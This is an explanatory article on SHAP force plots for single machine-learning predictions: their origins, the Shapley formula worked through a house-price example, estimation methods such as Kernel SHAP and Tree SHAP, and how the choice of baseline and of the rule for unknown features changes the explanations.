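# SHAP force plots: how they explain a single prediction and how lay readers understand them

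## What SHAP explains and where the force plot came from

A SHAP force plot is a chart that explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the method that computes the division, and the force plot is one of several ways to draw the result. Two researchers at the University of Washington published the force plot in 2016 and named the method SHAP in 2017. People now use both to explain predicted house prices, medical risks, incomes and much else.

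Suppose a homeowner asks a website what her house would sell for. The site's model predicts 250 (all amounts here are in thousands), and the site shows a horizontal bar below the number. Two red segments are labeled "floor area" and "garden", a blue one is labeled "road noise", and red meets blue at 250. A mark at 200 on the same scale is labeled "base value", which is the model's average prediction. The house's floor area raises the prediction by 45, the garden raises it by 20, and road noise lowers it by 15. The bar explains why the model's prediction for this house is 50 above its average. It reflects the housing market only indirectly, so if the model prices houses badly, the bar explains an inaccurate prediction.

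A model is a program, fitted by its developers to many past cases, that turns a list of facts about a case into a number. The facts are called features and the number is called the prediction. The prediction may be a price or a probability, such as the chance that a borrower repays a loan. The baseline, or base value, is the average of the model's predictions over a chosen set of cases, called the background data. A contribution, or SHAP value, is the signed amount that SHAP assigns to one feature for one prediction. The SHAP library's documentation describes the baseline as the value that the contributions start from. The baseline and the contributions always sum to the prediction, a property called additivity. For example, a baseline of 200 with contributions of +45, +20 and −15 gives a prediction of 250.

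Each feature's contribution is therefore a share of the difference between the prediction and the average. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, a 2021 paper, defines the force plot as a picture of how the features drive one prediction away from the average. The homeowner's plot explains the difference of 50 but not the average of 200.

### One prediction or the whole model

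A linear model needs no force plot. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so a short list of coefficients describes how it treats every house. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) observe that more accurate models usually can't be described so briefly. Their own demonstration model consisted of 2,000 decision trees. They point out that the relation between features and output is much easier to describe for a single case. Recent explanation methods had therefore summarised a model's behaviour around one prediction instead of describing the whole model.

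The explanation holds only for that case. The +45 for floor area applies to this house, and a house with a small floor area would probably have a negative contribution from the same feature. Where features interact, even two houses of identical size can have different contributions for size, because extra space may add less to the model's prediction beside a motorway than on a quiet lane. A homeowner who concludes from her plot that floor area has the most influence on the model's predictions in general is generalising from a single house.

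The kind of explanation a person needs depends on their role. Molnar (2023), in *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, retells the case of a pneumonia model that had learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real in the data because asthma patients had received early and aggressive treatment, but acting on it would have been dangerous. A developer looking for that sort of fault needs to see how asthma affects the model's predictions in general, while a patient or a rejected borrower usually wants to know about their own prediction.

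Single explanations can still be combined to show patterns in a model that no single plot could show. Lundberg and Lee rotated their plots by 90 degrees and stacked many of them side by side, ordered by similarity. They did this for a model that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Marital status was the most powerful predictor in the stacked plots, so they guessed that many of the recorded incomes were joint.

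### From a rule for sharing gains to a chart

SHAP's arithmetic is much older than the force plot. It comes from a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing what a group gains or spends among its members. Molnar illustrates the rule with three friends who share a $51 taxi ride home. Charlie lives furthest away, Bob insists on a luxury car, and Alice lives with Bob and would have taken a cheap one. Each pays the average of what they add to the fare across all the orders in which the three could have got in, which is $5.50 for Alice, $15.50 for Bob and $30 for Charlie. SHAP applies the same idea to a prediction, with features in place of passengers and the difference between the baseline and the prediction in place of the fare.

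Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, made that substitution for classifiers of any type. Their opening example is a Titanic passenger to whom a model gave a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% overall. Her sex accounted for the rise, while her third-class ticket lowered the figure and her being an adult lowered it slightly. This breakdown already includes the starting value, final value and signed amounts that make up most of a force plot. But it relied on a property of one simple kind of model, and the two researchers wanted a method that would work on all models.

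The general methods then in use hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if either input is 1. If either input is hidden, the other still makes the expression true, so the test wrongly implies that neither input matters. They instead considered every subset of inputs. With both inputs hidden, the expression is true in three of the four possible cases, so the starting value is 3/4. Once either input is known to be 1, the value rises to 1. Shapley's rule splits the 1/4 difference evenly, giving 1/8 to each input.

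*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) also reports an experiment with 122 computer science students. They saw a handful of cases with a model's predictions and had eight minutes per set, with pencil and paper, to work out what the model would predict for new cases. One set concerned how often crickets chirp, which in that model depended only on temperature; the other concerned how many insects an insecticide kills. The students made smaller errors when they also had the contributions for the example cases. This held even when the tasks with and without contributions concerned different problems, so practice on the same problem does not account for it. The result is encouraging but limited, because most of the students were in their first year, the problems had only three features, and the contributions came as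 plain numbers in a table. In the cricket problem, the contributions of two of the three features were zero, a strong hint that only temperature mattered.

The approach did not catch on at first. Molnar suggests this was partly because few people were yet interested in explaining models, the papers came without code, and the computation was slow.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, changed attitudes in the field. LIME generates artificial cases around the one in question, collects the model's predictions for them, and fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to nearby cases. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

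Lundberg and Lee connected the two lines of work later that year. Their workshop paper showed that LIME fits the same additive form as Shapley's rule and differs from it in how it weights the artificial cases. The name they gave their quantities, "expectation Shapley values", did not last, but their drawing did. Remarking that interpretability is closely tied to human perception, they presented a "simple visualization based on analogy with physical force". The output starts at the base value, red segments push it to the right, blue segments push it to the left, and the width of each segment equals the size of its contribution. They defend the arithmetic at length, with axioms and a uniqueness result, but they support the drawing only with the analogy and report no test of whether readers understand it as intended.

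According to the SHAP library's current README, force plots were introduced in "our Nature BME paper", a 2018 article about a warning system for operating theatres. But the workshop paper had already shown the design, including its colours, two years earlier.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which brought six existing explanation methods under one definition. The paper also reports two studies with participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In one, 30 people divided a "sickness score" between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0, where the group's profit equalled the highest individual score. (Shapley's rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing.) The participants' answers agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method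 for neural networks. This is evidence that Shapley's way of sharing credit seems natural to people who fully understand a small problem. The studies did not test whether people can read a force plot, since participants assigned the credit themselves.

The software probably introduced more people to force plots than either paper did. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the library's repository as created on 22 November 2016. The first chart in an early SHAP README, preserved in a copy of the project, is a red and blue force plot for a prediction of Boston house prices. The current README starts with the waterfall plot, which adds the same contributions one row at a time, and offers the force plot as another way to see the same explanation. Molnar considers the open code, with its range of ready-made charts, one of the main reasons for SHAP's success. The textbook chapter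 *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* dates SHAP's wide adoption from the 2017 paper and the library together. In spring 2026, a leaderboard of Python packages showed 12.3 million downloads of *shap* in 30 days. Automated installations inflate such counts, so the number of users is certainly smaller, though still large.

### Who sees the plots

Data scientists were the first audience for the plots and are still the main one. They draw them while building models, in fields that Molnar lists as including COVID-19 mortality, wastewater treatment and the price of gold. The plots also reach people who had no part in building the model and may have no idea how it works.

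Clinicians are one such group, and there is good reason to give them some explanation. Molnar describes Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospitals that warned of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) with a risk score but no explanation. Doctors asked the nurses who monitored the alarms why a patient who looked well had a high score. The nurses felt responsible for answering, so they searched the patients' charts and came up with their own theories. One believed that the model was picking up particular words in the medical record, although its developers had not trained it on text. People who get no explanation may well invent one, so a force plot should sometimes be compared with a wrong guess rather than with no explanation.

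Customers are another intended audience. *Designing Explainable Predictive Machine Learning Artifacts* (2023) demonstrates force plots for people who let their homes on Airbnb. It shows a predicted price for each of two listings, with an orange and green bar that breaks the price down by feature. The paper then presents the cheaper home's plot as showing the listing's potential for a higher price, which goes beyond what the plot shows. Each contribution is a part of the current prediction, and changing the feature would not necessarily change the price by that amount. Since researchers make this inference, hosts probably will too.

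Research participants are the third group outside the profession. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) included the force plot and the waterfall plot among six explanation charts in a user study about biased models. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared how understandable laypersons and doctors found SHAP charts with and without accompanying text. The laypersons' ratings rose most when text was added. Doctors may know no more about machine learning than other lay readers, but their medical knowledge supplies context that the chart leaves out, and the doctors in that study could interpret the SHAP output directly.

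The force plot appeared in 2016 and the library spread it, but controlled comparisons with untrained readers came only years later. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) observe that the charts became ubiquitous although nobody, to their knowledge, had formally evaluated them with lay users who had no background in AI. This slightly overstates the gap, given the two studies from 2025. Collaris and colleagues also cite a study in which the default charts of popular explanation tools confused even people with mathematical training and a fair knowledge of machine learning. Their own two experiments, with 546 participants and predicted house prices, compared the force plot with the waterfall plot and an ordinary bar chart.

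Three questions matter for the homeowner with 250 on her screen. Is the arithmetic sound, so that the 45 beside "floor area" has a definite meaning? Can she read that 45, and the 200 it is added to, off the bar without training? And does she use the numbers correctly, or does she conclude that paving over the garden would cost her exactly 20?

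## Computing the contributions for one prediction

Suppose the facts about the homeowner's house become known one at a time. Before any are known, the best estimate is the model's average prediction, 200. Each new fact raises or lowers that estimate by an amount that can depend on which facts came earlier. The 45 beside "floor area" is the average change from learning the floor area, taken over all the orders in which the facts could become known. SHAP calculates every feature's contribution this way.

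### The formula

Let S be a set of known features. Write v(S) for the model's average prediction when the features in S have the house's own values and the others vary over the background data. (There are several rules for filling in the others, and the choice can change every v(S).) The contribution of feature i is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

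The symbol φᵢ (phi) stands for the contribution of feature i, N for the set of all features and n for the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of features in S, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. The expression in square brackets is the change in the average prediction when i becomes known after the features in S. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By definition, 0! is 1.

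The fraction is a weight. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain it in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* by counting the orders in which the features can be arranged. There are n! orders. The features in S can be arranged in |S|! ways, and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The fraction is therefore the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, that share is 1/3 when i comes first, 1/6 when one particular feature comes before it, and 1/3 when both others do.

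### The house example in full

Three features give eight possible sets, and so eight average predictions. All eight appear in the calculation for floor area:

| Already known | Average without floor area | Average with floor area | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 240 | +40 | 1/3 |
| Garden | 210 | 270 | +60 | 1/6 |
| Road noise | 190 | 220 | +30 | 1/6 |
| Garden and road noise | 200 | 250 | +50 | 1/3 |

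Multiplying each change by its weight and adding up gives 13.3 + 10 + 5 + 16.7 = 45.

The same eight averages yield the other two contributions. Learning about the garden adds 10 at the start, 30 after floor area, 10 after road noise and 30 after both, for a weighted total of 3.3 + 5 + 1.7 + 10 = 20. Learning about the noise subtracts 10 at the start, 20 after floor area, 10 after the garden and 20 after both, for a weighted total of −15. The three contributions sum to 45 + 20 − 15 = 50, the difference between this house's prediction and the average.

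Written out order by order, the calculation looks like this:

| Order | Floor area | Garden | Road noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, garden, noise | +40 | +30 | −20 |
| Area, noise, garden | +40 | +30 | −20 |
| Garden, area, noise | +60 | +10 | −20 |
| Garden, noise, area | +50 | +10 | −10 |
| Noise, area, garden | +30 | +30 | −10 |
| Noise, garden, area | +50 | +10 | −10 |
| Average | +45 | +20 | −15 |

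Every row adds up to 50, but no single order gives 45, 20 and −15. Floor area contributes 30 in one row and 60 in another.

Order matters because the features interact. Floor area alone raises the average by 40 and the garden alone raises it by 10, but together they raise it by 70, so 20 comes from their interaction. Floor area and road noise together produce 10 less than the sum of their separate effects. In any one order, the whole interaction goes to whichever of the two features becomes known later. Averaging over all orders splits it equally between them. Floor area therefore gets its own 40, plus 10 from its interaction with the garden and minus 5 from its interaction with road noise.

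The total of 45 does not show this mixture. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) defines "SHAP interaction values", which report the parts separately, here as 40, 10 and −5.

In a model without interactions, the order in which features become known makes no difference. For a linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, provided the method draws unknown values from the background data without regard to the known ones. If such a model added 1 per square metre, a house 45 square metres larger than average would get +45 for its size in every order.

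### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Many other divisions of the 50 are possible, so the averaging needs a justification. Lundberg and Lee base theirs on three properties:

- Local accuracy is additivity under another name: the baseline plus the contributions equals the prediction.
- Missingness means that a feature already absent from the case gets a contribution of zero. The homeowner's three features are all present, so it has no bearing on her plot.
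- Consistency concerns two models. If a feature's effect in one model is at least as large as in the other, whatever else is known, then its contribution must be at least as large too.

Two small decision trees in the 2018 paper illustrate inconsistency. Both predict the risk of a disease from fever and cough. Model A gives a risk of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. Model B gives the same risks, plus 10 for anyone with a cough. With patients spread evenly over the four combinations of symptoms, the baseline is 20 for Model A and 25 for Model B.

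An older technique, the Saabas method, follows a patient down the tree and credits each symptom with the change in the prediction when the tree checks for that symptom. Model A checks for fever first, so a patient with both symptoms gets 20 for fever and 40 for cough. Model B checks for cough first, so the same patient gets 25 for cough and 40 for fever. Cough's credit falls from 40 to 25 even though cough always matters more in model B. With SHAP, cough's contribution rises from 30 to 35.

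By the theorem, only one division has the required properties once every v(S) is fixed. Sarpong and Commey outline Shapley's original proof, which uses a slightly different list of conditions, and the house example illustrates it. Any set of averages can be split into pieces that each belong to one group of features. Here the pieces are 40 for floor area, 10 for the garden, −10 for noise, 20 for area with garden and −10 for area with noise. Features outside a group have no effect on its piece, so they get none of it. Features inside the group are interchangeable within that piece, so they must share it equally. Adding up each feature's shares gives the only possible division.

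However, the 2017 version of the theorem has a gap. In 2016, Lundberg and Lee had included symmetry among their conditions, which requires two features with the same effect in every situation to get the same contribution. They dropped it a year later, arguing that consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis by van Batenburg (2025), disproves this with a counterexample that adds the features in the same fixed order for every model. The contributions add up correctly and are consistent, but they favour some features over others for no reason. In the example, two features are worth 1 each alone and 3 together, and the fixed order gives 2 to one and 1 to the other.

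Restoring symmetry, with conditions that cover only the features present, repairs the theorem. The thesis also corrects the formula printed with the theorem in 2017, whose contributions add up to 1 in a case where they should add up to 2. The Saabas method is inconsistent because its order changes with the tree. Lundberg and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to its use of a single order, but the counterexample shows that a single order is consistent if it stays the same.

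Even the repaired theorem applies only once the eight averages are fixed. A different rule for unknown features can produce different averages and, from them, a different but equally unique set of contributions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that each such variant satisfies the same conditions relative to its own averages. The theorem therefore can't be used to choose which variant the homeowner should see.

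### How people divide the credit themselves

Lundberg and Lee also used the two Mechanical Turk studies to test whether the division agrees with intuition, assuming that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. In one study, 30 people divided a sickness score that was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. The patient had both. The first symptom counted adds 5 and the second takes away 3, so SHAP gives each symptom the average, +1. In the other study, 52 people divided the $5 profit among three men.

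The paper reports the most common answer in each study, but not how many people gave it. The sickness problem is also an easy test because fever and cough play identical roles in it, so any rule that treats them alike and reaches the right total gives Shapley's answer. The profit problem is harder to get right by accident. For instance, dividing the $5 in proportion to the men's scores would give about $2.78 and $2.22 instead of $3 and $2.

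In the 2018 follow-up, 34 Mechanical Turk participants saw the tree for model A and divided the rise in risk from 20 to 80 between the two symptoms. Most often they split it equally, as SHAP does, though this problem is symmetrical too. A smaller group gave more to fever, the first question in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas method does.

In all three studies, participants were given the model's complete rule and produced the credits themselves. The homeowner gets the credits without the rule, so the results don't show whether she can read her plot.

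### Why exact calculation soon becomes impossible

Every additional feature doubles the number of sets. Three features have 8 sets, ten have 1,024 and twenty have about a million. Each set also requires an average over the background data, so with 100 background houses a model with twenty features has to run about 105 million times to explain one prediction. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around twenty features.

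Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) found the same limit when testing neural networks. In *Verified SHAP*, they ran the SHAP library's exact routine with 100 background cases. It took seconds for up to about a million sets, but beyond that it exhausted the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics card. Their own algorithm computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds for whole groups of sets at once, and splits the groups until the bounds are close enough. It gave exact contributions for 2²⁵ sets (about 34 million) in around five minutes, and fairly tight bounds for one dataset with 2⁶⁰ sets. It gave no tight bounds for three other datasets with fewer than 60 features. Most software therefore estimates the contributions, or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model.

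### Sampling orders

The simplest estimate uses a random selection of orders. The program shuffles the features and starts at the baseline. It makes the features known one by one in the shuffled order and records how much each one changes the prediction. It repeats this with new shuffles and averages the changes for each feature.

The estimates are right on average, but any single run has some random error. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. In the house example, the change for floor area has a standard deviation of about 9.6 across the six orders, so an estimate from 100 random orders would typically miss the true value of 45 by about 1, and one from 400 by about 0.5.

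Following each order with its reverse improves the estimates with little extra computation. The order area, garden, noise gives +40 for area, +30 for garden and −20 for noise, while the reverse order gives +50, +10 and −10 for the same features. Their averages, 45, 20 and −15, are the exact contributions, and the other two pairs of orders in the table give the same result. The averages are exact here because features interact only in pairs, and each pair appears once in each direction. Interactions among three or more features would leave some error.

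Programs can use the same feature orders for all features or draw separate ones for each. Sharing the orders halves the number of model evaluations and ensures that the contributions add up to the correct total. With separate orders, a program can sample more for features whose effects vary a lot, but the total may then be wrong.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples sets of features instead of orders and estimates all the contributions together by regression. It has four steps:

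1. Draw a number of sets at random. Very small and very large sets get the most weight: with 15 features, a set with one known feature has about 1,700 times the weight of a set with seven.
2. Compute the average prediction v(S) for each set drawn.
3. Fit a simple sum to these averages, consisting of the baseline plus one number for each known feature, so that the squared errors are as small as possible.
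4. Force the sum to equal the baseline when no features are known and the actual prediction when all are.

With every set included, the fitted numbers are exactly the SHAP values. In the house example, the six intermediate sets all have equal weight, and the best additive fit is again 45, 20 and −15. The fit is imperfect because the model isn't additive. It implies an average of 245 when only floor area is known, while the model's figure is 240.

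Using only some of the sets gives an estimate. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, repeated the calculation 250 times for one prediction about a person's income and compared the results with the true values. Nearly all the error came from random variation between runs rather than systematic bias, and the variance again fell in inverse proportion to the sample size. On average across four datasets, pairing each set with its complement (the features it leaves out) reached the same accuracy with about a ninth as many samples. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that if the model has no interactions, the estimate is exact once the sample contains enough different sets.

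The work required grows far more slowly than the number of possible sets. For an unbiased variant of Kernel SHAP, *Adalina* (2026) derives an upper limit on the number of sets needed. This limit grows with n log n divided by the square of the acceptable error, where n is the number of features. Going from 10 to 20 features raises the limit by a factor of about 2.6, other things being equal, while the number of possible sets grows 1,024-fold. Kernel SHAP also approaches the true values as the sample grows. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) contrasts Kernel SHAP with methods that fit a simpler model and report that model's contributions, which can stay wrong however large the sample.

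High accuracy still takes a lot of computation. Boetius and colleagues increased the Kernel SHAP sample size until their graphics card ran out of memory, but the estimates never became as accurate as their own exact results. A single run was quick but did not provide an estimate of its error. Repeating it 100 times to measure the error took 346 seconds on one dataset, compared with 25 seconds for the exact calculation.

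### Tree SHAP

Many models for tabular data are collections of decision trees. Tree SHAP computes contributions for these models without sampling. A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, or leaf, that holds a number. The calculation follows the matching branch if the feature in a question is known; otherwise it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. For model A, this gives average risks of 20 with neither symptom known, 40 with only one known and 80 with both known. Each symptom therefore contributes 30.

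Doing this separately for every set would again take exponential time, so Tree SHAP handles all the sets in a single pass. As it moves down each branch, it tracks the proportion of sets of each size that would reach that point, because the weights in the formula depend on size. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to divide the leaf's effect among the features in the questions that led there. It then adds up the results from all the trees, which works because the model's output is the sum of the trees' outputs.

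Tree SHAP is much faster than the direct method because its running time grows with the square of the tree's depth, not with 2ⁿ for n features. With 100 features and trees ten questions deep, 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, while the depth squared is 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

Tree SHAP has no random error, so it gives the same answer every time, but whether that answer is exact depends on the version. Chen and colleagues classify the "interventional" version, which fills in unknown features from a chosen set of background cases, as free of both bias and random error. The "path-dependent" version described above uses the tree's own branch counts, which only approximate how the unknown features vary once the others are known. Its contributions can therefore be systematically wrong, and running it again won't reveal the error.

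### Why a correct total is weak evidence

Anyone can check that 200 + 45 + 20 − 15 = 250. If the total is wrong, there is an error in the calculation or the contributions belong to a different output. But the total can be correct even when individual contributions are wrong, because their errors can cancel out. For example, adding contributions of +60, +10 and −20 to 200 also gives 250.

Some methods would pass this check whatever their errors. Suppose Kernel SHAP happened to draw only three sets for the homeowner's house: floor area, garden, and the two together. The regression would return +46.7, +16.7 and −13.3. All three are wrong, and no set in the sample included road noise, but they add up to exactly 50 because the fourth step fixes the total. Sampling with shared orders also gives the exact total after a single shuffle. Other programs correct a wrong total by spreading the gap evenly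 over all the features. Chen and colleagues note that this brings the contributions as a whole closer to the true values, but it can still push an individual one further away.

Their own comparison shows that a guaranteed total is a poor guide to accuracy. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, the paired form of Kernel SHAP approached the true values fastest. On a dataset with 280 features, the fastest methods were ones that sample each feature separately and do not guarantee the total.

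Random error is visible only when the calculation runs more than once. Covert and Lee estimate it during sampling, give each contribution a confidence interval, and suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest contributions. For the homeowner that gap is 60, so sampling would continue until the largest standard deviation was below 0.6. Without such an interval, readers could not tell a bar drawn from the three-set sample from one drawn from the exact values by its endpoint, since both would end at 250.

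## Choosing the baseline, the treatment of unknown features and the scale

Contributions with no estimation error can still mislead, because they depend on three choices that a force plot usually doesn't show: the cases in the background data, the rule for averaging over unknown features, and the scale of the prediction. A different choice can turn a red segment blue, or give a segment to a feature that the model never uses.

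### The baseline

Suppose a lender's score adds 2 points for every thousand of income, and an applicant earns 40 thousand. Because the score is linear, income contributes 2 times the difference between the applicant's income and the average in the background data. If the background data cover all applicants, whose average income is 35 thousand, the contribution is 2 × (40 − 35) = +10. If they cover only approved applicants, who earn 55 thousand on average, the contribution becomes 2 × (40 − 55) = −30, even though the applicant, the model and the score are the same.

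Both numbers are correct. The +10 helps explain why this score differs from the average applicant's, and the −30 helps explain why it is lower than the scores of people who got the loan. A rejected applicant probably wants the second explanation, but with all applicants as the background, the plot of a rejection would show income in red, as a point in the applicant's favour.

*The Explanation Game* (2019) therefore recommends first stating the question, including the alternative to compare against, and then choosing background data to match. The default baseline is usually the average prediction over all the data. It requires no judgement about who belongs in the comparison, and it gives every case the same starting point. But the average may be a prediction that nobody would expect, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that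 there may be no case with the average outcome. If a model values half of all houses at 100 and the other half at 300, its average prediction is 200, even though it values no house at that price.

A very broad background can also produce contributions that are true but not useful. *Do not explain without context* (Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues, 2021) explains a model's estimate of a goalkeeper's market value. Compared with all footballers, his rating of 82 for goalkeeping reflexes raised his predicted value more than any other feature did, but this mostly reflects the fact that he is a goalkeeper. The rating raised the prediction less when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and lowered it when he was compared with the most valuable ones. The homeowner's plot could change in the same way. If every house in the background data had the same road noise as hers, the contribution of −15 would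 become zero, even though the noise at her house had not changed.

In a credit example from the same paper, income was the most important feature when the baseline was all applicants or those who had repaid their loans. When the baseline was defaulters, income mattered less than missed payments and the use of revolving credit (credit cards and similar accounts). The contribution of revolving credit also changed sign between baselines. The plots for all applicants and for those who had repaid looked alike because most applicants had repaid.

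Some methods use a single invented case as the baseline, often with every feature set to zero. This is simple to compute, but zero can be arbitrary. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses height, weight and gender. The same person's gender contributes either 0 or −10, depending on which gender the developers code as 0, although both versions make identical predictions. Setting every feature to its average removes that problem in a linear model, but it compares people with someone who is half male and half female.

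Using real background cases avoids such inventions. When the software draws the unknown values from these cases without regard to the known ones, a feature's final contribution is the average of its contributions against each case. This average can hide a lot of variation. For example, the income of 40 thousand contributes +20 against an approved applicant who earns 30 thousand, but −80 against one who earns 80 thousand.

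For rejected applicants there are several reasonable comparison groups:

- All approved applicants are easy to define, but many of them may be nothing like the person asking. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) prefers similar applicants who were successful.
- The nearest point at which the model would approve the loan shows the smallest sufficient change. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) warns that this point is itself uncertain, because the approval boundary comes from data, and that it differs for every applicant, which makes it hard to explain to customers.
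- A baseline can share the applicant's own values for anything they cannot change. Those features then contribute nothing, and the explanation covers only what is in the applicant's power. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) suggests this for loans, but adds that readers then have more to keep in mind, and that sometimes no baseline is clearly better than another.

Even two baseline groups with nearly the same description can lead to different explanations. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explained 400 declined applications in each of five simulated credit datasets. They compared each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model's trees sorted them most like the applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined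 applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true formula for risk changed it for only about 7%.

One of these applicants had recently paid very late and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The randomly drawn group also used 53% on average, so revolving credit contributed −0.07 to the risk, measured in log-odds (the scale on which the model adds up risk). Late payments contributed +1.87. Everyone in the more similar group also had a late payment on record, but they used only 27% of their credit. Compared with them, late payments contributed +0.61, and revolving credit became the leading reason at +1.14. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large, so it is not typical. But the total gap was nearly the same in both comparisons (1.76 and 1.75), so the base value would be in practically the same place on both plots, and a reader couldn't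 tell from it which group was used.

Changing the background data changes the distribution that the software approximates, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes, so more computation would not remove the resulting difference between explanations.

US law does not settle the choice of baseline either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the rule on credit rejections, allows lenders to find reasons by comparing an applicant either with people at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants. In the income example, a lender using all applicants would have no cause to list income as a reason, but one using narrowly approved applicants might list it first if they earn more than 40 thousand.

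A poor choice of baseline sometimes shows in the plot. A rejection may have mostly favourable segments, or the largest segment may belong to a feature that everyone in the relevant group shares, such as good reflexes among goalkeepers. A more reliable check is to recompute the plot with a second plausible comparison group and see whether the leading features or their signs change.

### Unknown features

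Besides the baseline, the calculation needs average predictions for cases in which only some features are known. There are two common rules for filling in the unknown features. The marginal rule draws their values from the background data without regard to the known features, while the conditional rule uses only values that fit the known ones. Suppose a house model uses floor area and number of bedrooms, and only the floor area is known, at 40 square metres. The marginal rule would include nine-bedroom versions of this house if the background data contained nine-bedroom houses. The conditional rule would use only the numbers of bedrooms found in houses of about 40 square metres.

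The two rules agree when features are independent of each other. They differ most when one feature duplicates another. Take a model that uses only feature A, and let feature B be an exact copy of A that the model ignores. For one case, the prediction is 10 above the baseline. The averages, measured from the baseline, are:

| Known features | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
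| A only | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

Under the marginal rule, learning A always adds 10 and learning B never adds anything, so A gets 10 and B gets 0. Under the conditional rule, B gives the same information as A. Whichever is learned first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5 when averaged over the two orders. Both results add up to the correct total, and the uniqueness theorem gives no reason to prefer either rule.

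In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the two positions their usual names. They call marginal contributions "true to the model" because a feature the model ignores gets no credit, and conditional contributions "true to the data" because features that carry the same information share the credit. They argue that neither is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose.

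Its first example is a linear model of the risk of dying within five years, fitted to survey data on 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). The marginal rule gave BMI no credit, but the conditional rule gave it some because BMI is correlated with features the model uses. Crediting an unused feature is odd if the plot is supposed to show what the model does, but it can be useful to an auditor. A lender may leave a protected characteristic such as ethnicity out of a model that still depends on it through other features, and conditional contributions can reveal this. According to the paper, simpler checks for correlation can too.

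For loans, Chen, Janizek and colleagues recommend the marginal rule. They trained a logistic regression (a linear model of the log-odds) to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by contribution and set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the marginal rule. This result follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because in such a model a feature's marginal contribution is exactly how far the log-odds move when the feature is set to its average. The test confirms that marginal contributions describe this model, but it does not show that real applicants could change one feature without changing related ones.

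The paper's example in favour of conditional contributions comes from cancer research. The researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a type of model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional contributions recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal ones. A biologist would use such a model only as a means of finding genes worth testing. The paper adds that the marginal rule can have a similar effect if the model spreads its weight over correlated genes.

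The main objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on impossible cases. In the example with the copy, it combines one case's A with another case's B, although the two are always equal. This is harmless if the model ignores B, but suppose a second model computes 4A − 3B. It makes the same predictions as the first on every real case, since A and B are equal. For this model, the marginal rule gives A a contribution of +40 and B one of −30, while the conditional rule still gives them 5 each. Someone who wants to be true to the model can argue that the two programs are different, and that an engineer should know what would happen if the data for B were wrong. Those who prefer to be true to the data can object that +40 and −30 describe behaviour that no correctly recorded case will produce.

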